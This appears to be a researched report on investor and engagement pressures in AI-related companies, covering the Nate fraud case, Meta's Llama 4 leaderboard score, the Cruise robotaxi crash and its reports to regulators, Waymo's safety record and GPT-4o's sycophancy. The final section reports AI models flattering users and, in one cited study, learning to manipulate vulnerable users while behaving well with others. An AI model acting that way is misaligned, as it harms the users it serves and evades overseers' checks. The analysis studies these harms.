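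Most of Nate's staff did not know the automation rate either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and called it a trade secret. Nate used hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines. In the fall of 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had engineers build bots, simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been set up for. He had earlier told investors that such bots crashed whenever a shop added a product.

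In June 2022 *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger responded that people helped only with payment risks, unusual purchases, and labelling data and training the AI. Nate could not complete its next funding round and dissolved in January 2023. Its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

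MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond and could live in Spain. Neither the criminal case nor the SEC's civil suit had reached trial by June 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. The criminal court had set a conference for November 5. The civil suit was further behind because the SEC had needed to deliver the papers to Saniger in Spain.

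### Investors as victims and as a cause

The documented loss fell on Nate's investors, who had put in more than $40 million. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors allege that shoppers lost money, and shoppers whose orders arrived on time may not have cared who placed them. But they had not agreed to have call-centre workers place their orders, which presumably let strangers see their addresses and perhaps their payment details. They may also have waited longer than the investors on the VIP list. These harms are real but small compared with the investors' losses, and neither agency made them part of its case.

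Investors had a good reason to ask about automation. If a worker earns $6 an hour and spends five minutes on each purchase, labour costs 50 cents an order however large the company grows. Working software handles each extra order for almost nothing. The share of orders handled by software could therefore determine whether the same app was a modest call-centre business or the kind of rare, enormous success that a venture fund needs. Blood in the Machine's *AI profiteering is now indistinguishable from trolling* argues that startups with similar products also need a story that attracts investors and the press.

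So the funding system rewarded the claim that Saniger allegedly made. This does not mean that the investors caused the alleged fraud. One fund asked the right question, and the SEC says the fund received a misleading answer. Saniger may have expected the AI to work soon, and many startups do a job by hand while they build the software for it, which is legal if they are honest about it. The June 2021 message, if genuine, rules out an honest mistake about how much of the work Nate had automated by then.

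The $3 million share sale is the clearest sign of a personal motive. Broughman and Wansley describe early share sales as part of what venture capitalists offer founders in return for taking risks. The sale let Nate's founder take money out while the later investors still depended on technology that did not work. It would also have weakened the usual reason for trusting founders, which is that they lose too if the company fails.

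### Builder.ai and earlier cases

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps and counted Microsoft among its investors, entered insolvency in May 2025. According to press reports at the time, it had cut its revenue figure for 2024 from about $220 million to about $55 million, and a lender had seized $37 million from its accounts. The higher figure would have misled investors about how much customers were buying, even if every claim about the technology was true.

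Another claim, that Builder.ai's AI was really 700 engineers in India, spread much further on social media. Former employees disputed this in interviews with Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*. They said the company used hundreds of developers to build customers' apps, but that a smaller team was also making working AI tools. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that the company exaggerated its use of AI, so the suspicion had some basis, but the evidence for a Nate-style deception is much weaker than the evidence for inflated revenue. Builder.ai's customers also had more to lose than Nate's, because a small business that has paid for a half-built app may have to start again, while a shopper whose app closes can go back to the retailer's website.

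US authorities had pursued exaggerated claims about AI before Nate. Quinn Emanuel lists several cases:

| Company | What the SEC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It said that it used AI to predict which companies would succeed | $225,000 penalty in 2024, without admitting or denying the findings |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty in 2024, on the same terms |
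| Kubient, an advertising technology company | Its IPO documents described successful tests of AI fraud-detection software, although the software had analysed no actual data | The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day |

The SEC applied this legal theory before the AI boom, making similar allegations against Theranos, which raised more than $700 million for a blood-testing machine that could perform only a few of the promised tests. Many of these cases involve investor funding, but not always venture capital. Kubient, for example, made its claims to the general public when it listed its shares. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, puts more weight on competition, which pushes companies to appear technologically advanced.

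The Nate case is the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, according to Quinn Emanuel. Because the earlier companies settled, courts have had little chance to decide where optimism about a product becomes fraud. Even a complete victory for the SEC would do little for Nate's users, because the agency wants Saniger to give up his gains, pay penalties and stay out of the management of public companies. The rules did cover customers in the Delphia and Global Predictions cases, which came under a different law that protects the clients of investment advisers.

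### Llama 4's borrowed score

The leaderboard on which Meta advertised Llama 4 began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types in a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess and video game players. If model A has a score of *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has a score of *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected chance that A beats B is

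1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

Models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of contests, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. A model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Two models can be ranked against each other without ever meeting, as long as a chain of other contests connects them.

Llama 4 Maverick, a mid-sized model, was free for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, compared it with models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*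 quotes a report by the news site *The Verge* that researchers then found fine print in which Meta admitted that the version on the leaderboard was not the one it had released.

Arena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a user's April 11 post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

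Meta told *The Verge* that it experimented with many versions, that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, a separate accusation that the leaderboard episode does not support. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its version correctly.

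Arena was less forgiving, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. But Arena bears some responsibility. A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had published rules that limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. On a plain reading, those rules excluded the experimental version unless Meta offered it elsewhere.

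Reporters covering the launch and developers choosing a model were the most likely to be misled. A developer who picked Maverick for its score got a model with a different style and a much lower ranking than the one that earned the score. There is no documented injury or financial loss comparable to that of Nate's investors, and a careful developer could test the free model before relying on it. The likely harms were wasted time and computing, and some lost trust in leaderboards.

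Venture funding cannot explain Meta's conduct, because Meta is a profitable public company that did not need a leaderboard score to raise money. It may have wanted to impress shareholders, but it did not mention them in its replies. A simpler explanation is that Meta wanted to look competitive, which fits the announcement's comparisons with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

### Choosing the best of many versions

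Arena also lets companies test unreleased models under false names. A company can submit several versions, see their scores in private and release the one that did best. Suppose it submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300, and luck in the voting gives each copy a score of 1,290 or 1,310 with equal probability.

| Copies tested | Chance that at least one scores 1,310 | Average score of the best copy |
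|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,300 |
| 2 | 75% | 1,305 |
| 5 | 97% | 1,309 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1,310 |

The company gains up to 10 points without improving anything. New votes gradually remove this advantage, since luck does not carry over to them.

If the versions really differ, the advantage from testing several of them lasts however many people vote. Suppose a company tests versions with true scores of 1,280, 1,300 and 1,320 and releases the best one, while a rival with better models on average releases its only candidate, at 1,310. The company will rank above the rival, and the score is accurate in the sense that voters do prefer its model. But the model may not be more useful, because voters may have preferred it for longer answers and emoticons.

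*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much companies use this option. It drew on records of two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers, and on further contests collected from the site to identify the disguised models. For January to March 2025, it found 27 private versions from Meta, all from just before the release of Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta.

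To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company can exploit that noise by entering several copies and discarding the ones that score lower.

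The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot both come from the same assumptions, since testing more versions should help more. Arena objected that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes came in.

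The gain from choosing the best of several versions depends on how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 versions is on average about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 50 about 2.2. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 versions requires about 27. Arena's gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires only about 5, roughly what luck alone would produce after a few thousand votes. Across that range of standard deviations, Meta's gain from 27 versions could be anywhere from about 10 points to about 130. Nobody outside Meta and Arena can determine the actual gain without the private scores.

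Willison found Arena's response disappointing because it did not address companies' incentive to build for the leaderboard. A company that can enter dozens of versions and hide the failures has that incentive even if each attempt gains little. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is useful to everyone. That defence is reasonable when customers get the chosen version, but it does not cover Maverick, which fell from second place to 32nd because of a change of model, not luck in the voting.

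Singh and colleagues also argue that frequent testing gives companies data they can train on. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment does not show the same gain among human voters. It still suggests that a model can improve on Arena's kind of question without improving much at anything else.

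Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. Arena relies on companies for new models. It denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any provider could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

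### How the leaderboard's rules changed

After the dispute, LMArena made its records easier to check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to publish, from June 2025, a list of models retired from the contests. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had largely disappeared from the contests, while the official list had 47. LMArena also promised to publish, from July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could recalculate the scores.

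Under Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that a company tested in secret gets only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. In its first reply to the paper, Arena planned this label only for companies that tested more than ten models at once. The label deals with luck in the voting, but a preliminary score can still appear on launch day, when reporters are most likely to quote it.

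The rules also address what Meta did. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must also make the model available to the public within two weeks of the score's release and keep it accessible to Arena for at least 30 days.

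Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score, including those of versions a company decides not to release. Its rules also set no fixed limit on private versions, though Singh and colleagues suggested three at a time. A company can still test many versions, withdraw the weak ones and keep their scores private.

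## Cruise and Waymo, two robotaxi companies that expanded at different speeds

The harm from Nate and Llama 4 was mostly lost money or time, but a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, can injure someone who never ordered a ride. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo ran competing robotaxi services in San Francisco. Both had billions of dollars from outside investors and a wealthy majority owner, which was General Motors (GM) for Cruise and Google's parent, Alphabet, for Waymo. Cruise lost its California permits that October and never reopened its driverless service, while Waymo kept growing.

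### Cruise's owners and targets

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 in a deal that valued the company, which had about 40 engineers, at $1 billion. Two years later the Vision Fund, run by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. GM (2018) announced that the fund would pay $900 million immediately and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". Cruise therefore had to get its cars ready to launch to collect 60% of the money.

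GM (2021) told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, when GM's total revenue averaged about $140 billion. Two months later, GM replaced Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, with Kyle Vogt, one of Cruise's founders. According to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022), Ammann reportedly wanted an IPO, while GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wanted Cruise to help develop features for GM's own cars.

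Cruise opened its driverless service to the public in February 2022, which was the condition for SoftBank's second payment. In March GM bought SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion and took over its $1.35 billion commitment. Vogt said that Cruise had enough cash and did not need the distraction of an IPO.

Cruise began charging passengers that June. In September, Jin (2022) reported that Vogt was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025, half of what GM was then investing in Cruise each year. Cruise had up to 70 driverless cars on the road at once in San Francisco. Vogt planned to double or triple that number by the end of the year and to enter Phoenix and Austin within 90 days. He said the technology was "no longer the main bottleneck", although Cruise had recalled 80 cars after a crash in June injured two people.

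Cruise's staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready. For a *Fortune* investigation of Cruise's collapse, Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contractors. One said the cars were not ready and described them freezing in the middle of intersections. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch and reduced the fleet when small problems appeared. A third person described a target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023 and said Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

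The most direct allegation about investors came from an anonymous letter sent to a California regulator in 2022, which CBT News covered in *Anonymous whistleblower accuses GM-backed Cruise of chaotic safety culture*. The writer, who claimed to work at Cruise, alleged that employees were afraid to admit the cars were not ready because of what managers and investors expected. Cruise defended its safety record. An unsigned letter is weak evidence, but this one was written more than a year before the crash, so its claims were not made in hindsight.

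### The crash and what regulators heard

On the night of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath. The robotaxi then tried to clear the lane by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

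The first news stories blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Its managers focused on correcting those stories, and showed reporters a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, an engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. More than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials.

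Cruise's staff decided to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud in their meetings with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency. A bad internet connection disrupted the video in both meetings. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the car's second movement. Cruise continued to give reporters the incomplete account.

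Cruise sent NHTSA the video on October 3 but did not give the DMV a copy until ten days after the meeting. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it filed on October 3 and October 11. Cruise first described it in a report on November 3.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with them. It did not list pressure from investors as a cause, and it found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but it worked for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe.

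Ten months later Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, although a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. Cruise had sent NHTSA the video, which is evidence that it did not plan to hide the dragging completely. But its written account was still wrong eight days later, after its managers had had plenty of time to correct it.

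### Why the permit mattered more than the fines

California requires robotaxi companies to hold permits from two agencies. The DMV decides whether a company may test or operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. San Francisco, which has little control over robotaxis, had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023, the commission nevertheless let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

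The DMV can also limit a company's growth without closing it. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet that August, after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck. By October Cruise was asking to expand again. On October 16 a DMV official indicated that the department wanted to resolve its questions about the crash before considering the request, which gave Cruise a commercial reason to end the questioning.

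On October 24, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as the main reasons that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could resume driverless operations. Barra described Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts that same day.

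The suspension covered only California, but Cruise soon paused its service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. Vogt resigned, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees.

| Consequence for Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty to NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Settlement offered to the CPUC | $112,500 |
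| Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million |

The three payments to government totaled about $2.1 million, or roughly nine hours of funding at the rate of about $2 billion a year that GM had been investing in Cruise. Fines that small would hardly deter a company that could gain a year's lead over a rival. Losing the permit, however, stopped the business that GM was funding. The federal agreements also required regular reports and better safety compliance, which may have mattered more than the money.

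A permit system works only if the regulator learns about incidents. The DMV said that it heard about the dragging from another agency, and it might have acted later if a bad connection had also kept city officials from learning about it. Permit rules also varied by state, and Texas, where Cruise was expanding, did not then require a comparable permit. Still, California could stop a dangerous service without waiting for a lawsuit or proving a crime. No agency had that power over chatbots when Cruise lost its permits.

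GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the company's robotaxi service in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring. It shifted engineering work to driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners.

### Waymo's slower start

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, four years before Cruise was founded. It first took outside money in 2020, when it raised about $3 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Alphabet contributed to these rounds and remained the majority owner, but venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia also invested.

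Waymo also made promises it could not keep. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years, enough for a million trips a day. It opened a small service in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2018, with employees behind the wheel. It did not offer driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. When Vogt announced his revenue target in September 2022, Waymo's passengers in San Francisco were still riding free with a safety driver.

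Waymo waited until it had several years of driverless experience before expanding much faster. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, followed by Los Angeles that November and Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It was providing about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026.

### Waymo's crash rates, recalls and investigations

Waymo publishes its crashes per million driverless miles and compares them with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. For example, if people had four injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.8, Waymo's rate would be 80% lower. A crash counts no matter who caused it. The human estimate comes mainly from police records, and Waymo's researchers adjust it for minor crashes that nobody reports and for the busier streets where robotaxis tend to drive.

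In a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In February 2026 Waymo reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles.

Adjusting for unreported crashes changes the comparison with human drivers only modestly. NHTSA estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%. Insurance records also suggest a large reduction. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles and counted two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

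Waymo's staff took part in all of this research. Most of the miles were driven on city streets in warm places, so the results may not hold for snow or motorways. Waymo's 127 million miles are also too few for a reliable comparison of death rates. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about 1.6 deaths over that distance.

A low overall crash rate can also hide particular faults. By the end of 2025 Waymo had recalled its software four times:

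| Date | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two robotaxis hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it |
| June 2024 | 672 | A robotaxi hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |

The school bus problem is the most worrying, because Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 and another after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact and that the company contacted NHTSA the same day. Faults like these become more urgent as the fleet grows, because a software mistake affects thousands of cars at once.

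### How much investors explain

Cruise's case is mainly relevant to two of the three claims about investor pressure, those about early expansion and customer accountability. Waymo also had large investments and ambitious forecasts but did not have a failure like Cruise's, so these alone were not enough to cause one. Although Waymo missed its 2018 forecast by years, it still kept safety drivers in its San Francisco cars. Investor pressure therefore did not force companies to rush, though it may have made rushing more likely at a company with other weaknesses.

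The timing is also evidence against explaining Cruise's expansion by venture capital alone. Cruise grew fastest after SoftBank had left and GM had ruled out an IPO. SoftBank's delayed payment may have encouraged the 2022 launch, but it cannot explain fleet decisions in 2023. GM's promises to its shareholders fit the timing better. EV inFocus' *GM defiant on $1bn Cruise revenue* reported that GM's finance chief defended the revenue targets, and it noted that Cruise had to expand before it could break even. But no public document shows that Vogt added cars because GM or its shareholders demanded it.

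GM could not easily have been as patient with robotaxis as Alphabet was, even with the same faith in the technology. In 2022, GM made a profit of about $10 billion and Alphabet made about $60 billion. Spending $2 billion a year on robotaxis was equal to a fifth of GM's profit but only a thirtieth of Alphabet's. GM was also paying for a costly move to electric cars.

Cruise's management is at least as good an explanation as risk-seeking investors. *The New York Times*, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*, reported that insiders blamed a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed before safety. Vogt wanted to beat Waymo as Uber had beaten Lyft. Wansley, one of the two law professors behind the theory of risk-seeking investors, told the newspaper that Vogt was "willing to take risks" and to move quickly. A founder like that may not have needed investors to push him.

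Cruise's technology was also younger. According to Michigan Public (2023), *The New York Times* had reported that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. *The Intercept* had reported that the cars had trouble detecting children. Fast growth leaves less time to correct such weaknesses. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in five million miles. On average, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month will encounter it after about four years, and a fleet that drives a million miles a month will encounter it after five months. The risk per mile is the same, but the first fleet's engineers have had much longer to find the fault in testing.

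Bad luck also played a part. Cruise said the crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury over that distance is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, so the crash alone is not enough to show that Cruise was more dangerous than Waymo or a human driver. Nobody knows how a Waymo car would have reacted if the Nissan had thrown the woman in front of it.

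Cruise chose to stay silent about its car dragging the woman, which supports the claim that business incentives affect accountability, although she was a bystander rather than a customer. The motives on record are anger at the news coverage and a wish to expand in San Francisco. Any owner would have gained from that expansion, not only investors.

Cruise and Waymo show that outside investment does not always lead to a failure like Cruise's. But two companies are too few to measure how much it raises the risk, especially since they also differed in age, leadership, technology and the wealth of their parent companies. Comparing Cruise before and after SoftBank's departure would remove some of those differences. However, Vogt took over as chief executive only three months before SoftBank left, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of losing a venture investor from the effect of gaining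 a more aggressive chief executive.

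## GPT-4o, Character.AI and the pursuit of user engagement

California officials could watch a video of Cruise's crash and suspend a permit, but a chatbot can do harm in a private conversation that no regulator sees, sometimes while the user is enjoying it. Companies judge a chatbot's appeal partly by engagement, meaning how often and how long people use it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the companion app Character.AI both had devoted users, and bereaved families have sued the makers of both.

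### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported in an article also run by the Sun Journal that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper anonymously. A representative of the preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, called the timing of the tests "squeezed", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI replied that the launch was stressful for the safety team but that the company did not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

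Lawyers suing OpenAI allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year. They say he moved up the launch after learning that Google would present a new version of its Gemini model on May 14. Google did hold its annual conference that day, which is consistent with the allegation, but no public document shows how OpenAI chose the date.

The hurried tests may matter less to the lawsuits than they seem to, because a few more weeks of the same tests could still have missed what happens when a lonely person talks to the model every day for months. OpenAI has since written that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI knew of the risk to lonely users in general terms, and warned in an August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o that users might form relationships with the model and feel less need for other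 people.

### How users' ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

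OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on whether users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer.

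Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone asks whether to quit a job to start a doubtful business, and the model writes two answers.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The honest answer wins until the ratings count for 40% of the total. Beyond that point, training rewards flattery, even if nobody wants a flattering model. The main signal still scores the honest answer higher, but it has too little weight to decide the outcome. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including some to the model's memory and the freshness of its data.

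Ratings favour flattery partly because users give them immediately. A person can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may need months to learn that a business idea it praised was bad. Training on user feedback can also cause worse problems than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked only average conversations would probably miss this.

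Before the April release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not check for it. OpenAI chose to launch because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

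Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and discussed sycophancy with colleagues. An A/B test had shown that people were more likely to return to the new version. If the report is right, OpenAI's testers had identified the problem, and the company trusted its usage figures over their judgment.

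OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation that week and the longer one on May 2. Cruise, by contrast, took a month to tell the federal regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But anyone with an account could see OpenAI's fault, so the company had little to gain from staying silent.

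OpenAI also promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It would add sycophancy tests, give its expert testers' impressions more weight and announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but someone who depends on a chatbot may report being satisfied for years.

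### Users' protests at losing GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people complained that the new model was colder, and some grieved as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that month, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions to keep the model.

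The protests suggest that OpenAI was not simply forcing an addictive product on unwilling customers. Many of these users were adults who had compared two models and were willing to pay for the older one. Some said it helped them through illness or isolation, and suddenly removing a companion can cause distress. But their loyalty does not prove that GPT-4o was good for them, because people also become attached to things that make their lives worse. It does show how hard it was for OpenAI to remove a feature that users liked, even after the company had acknowledged its risks.

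Altman's position changed with the complaints. In October 2025 he announced that an upcoming version of ChatGPT would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that users could have a chatbot that acted like a friend, but only if they wanted one, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

### Experiments on what sycophancy does to users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects ordinary users. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Some of the material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum members had judged the writer to be at fault, the models' responses supported the writer about half the time.

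Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company comparing the two chatbots by users' ratings would therefore choose the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to make amends. The experiment measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have faded before they next met the other person.

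Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and tended to regard them as unbiased.

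Rathje and colleagues separated validation from the selection of facts, and found that one-sided facts made opinions more extreme while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that a company could in principle make a chatbot that is warm about the person and balanced about the evidence. But the company cannot use thumbs-up ratings to reward warmth separately from the choice of facts, because each rating records only that the user liked the whole answer.

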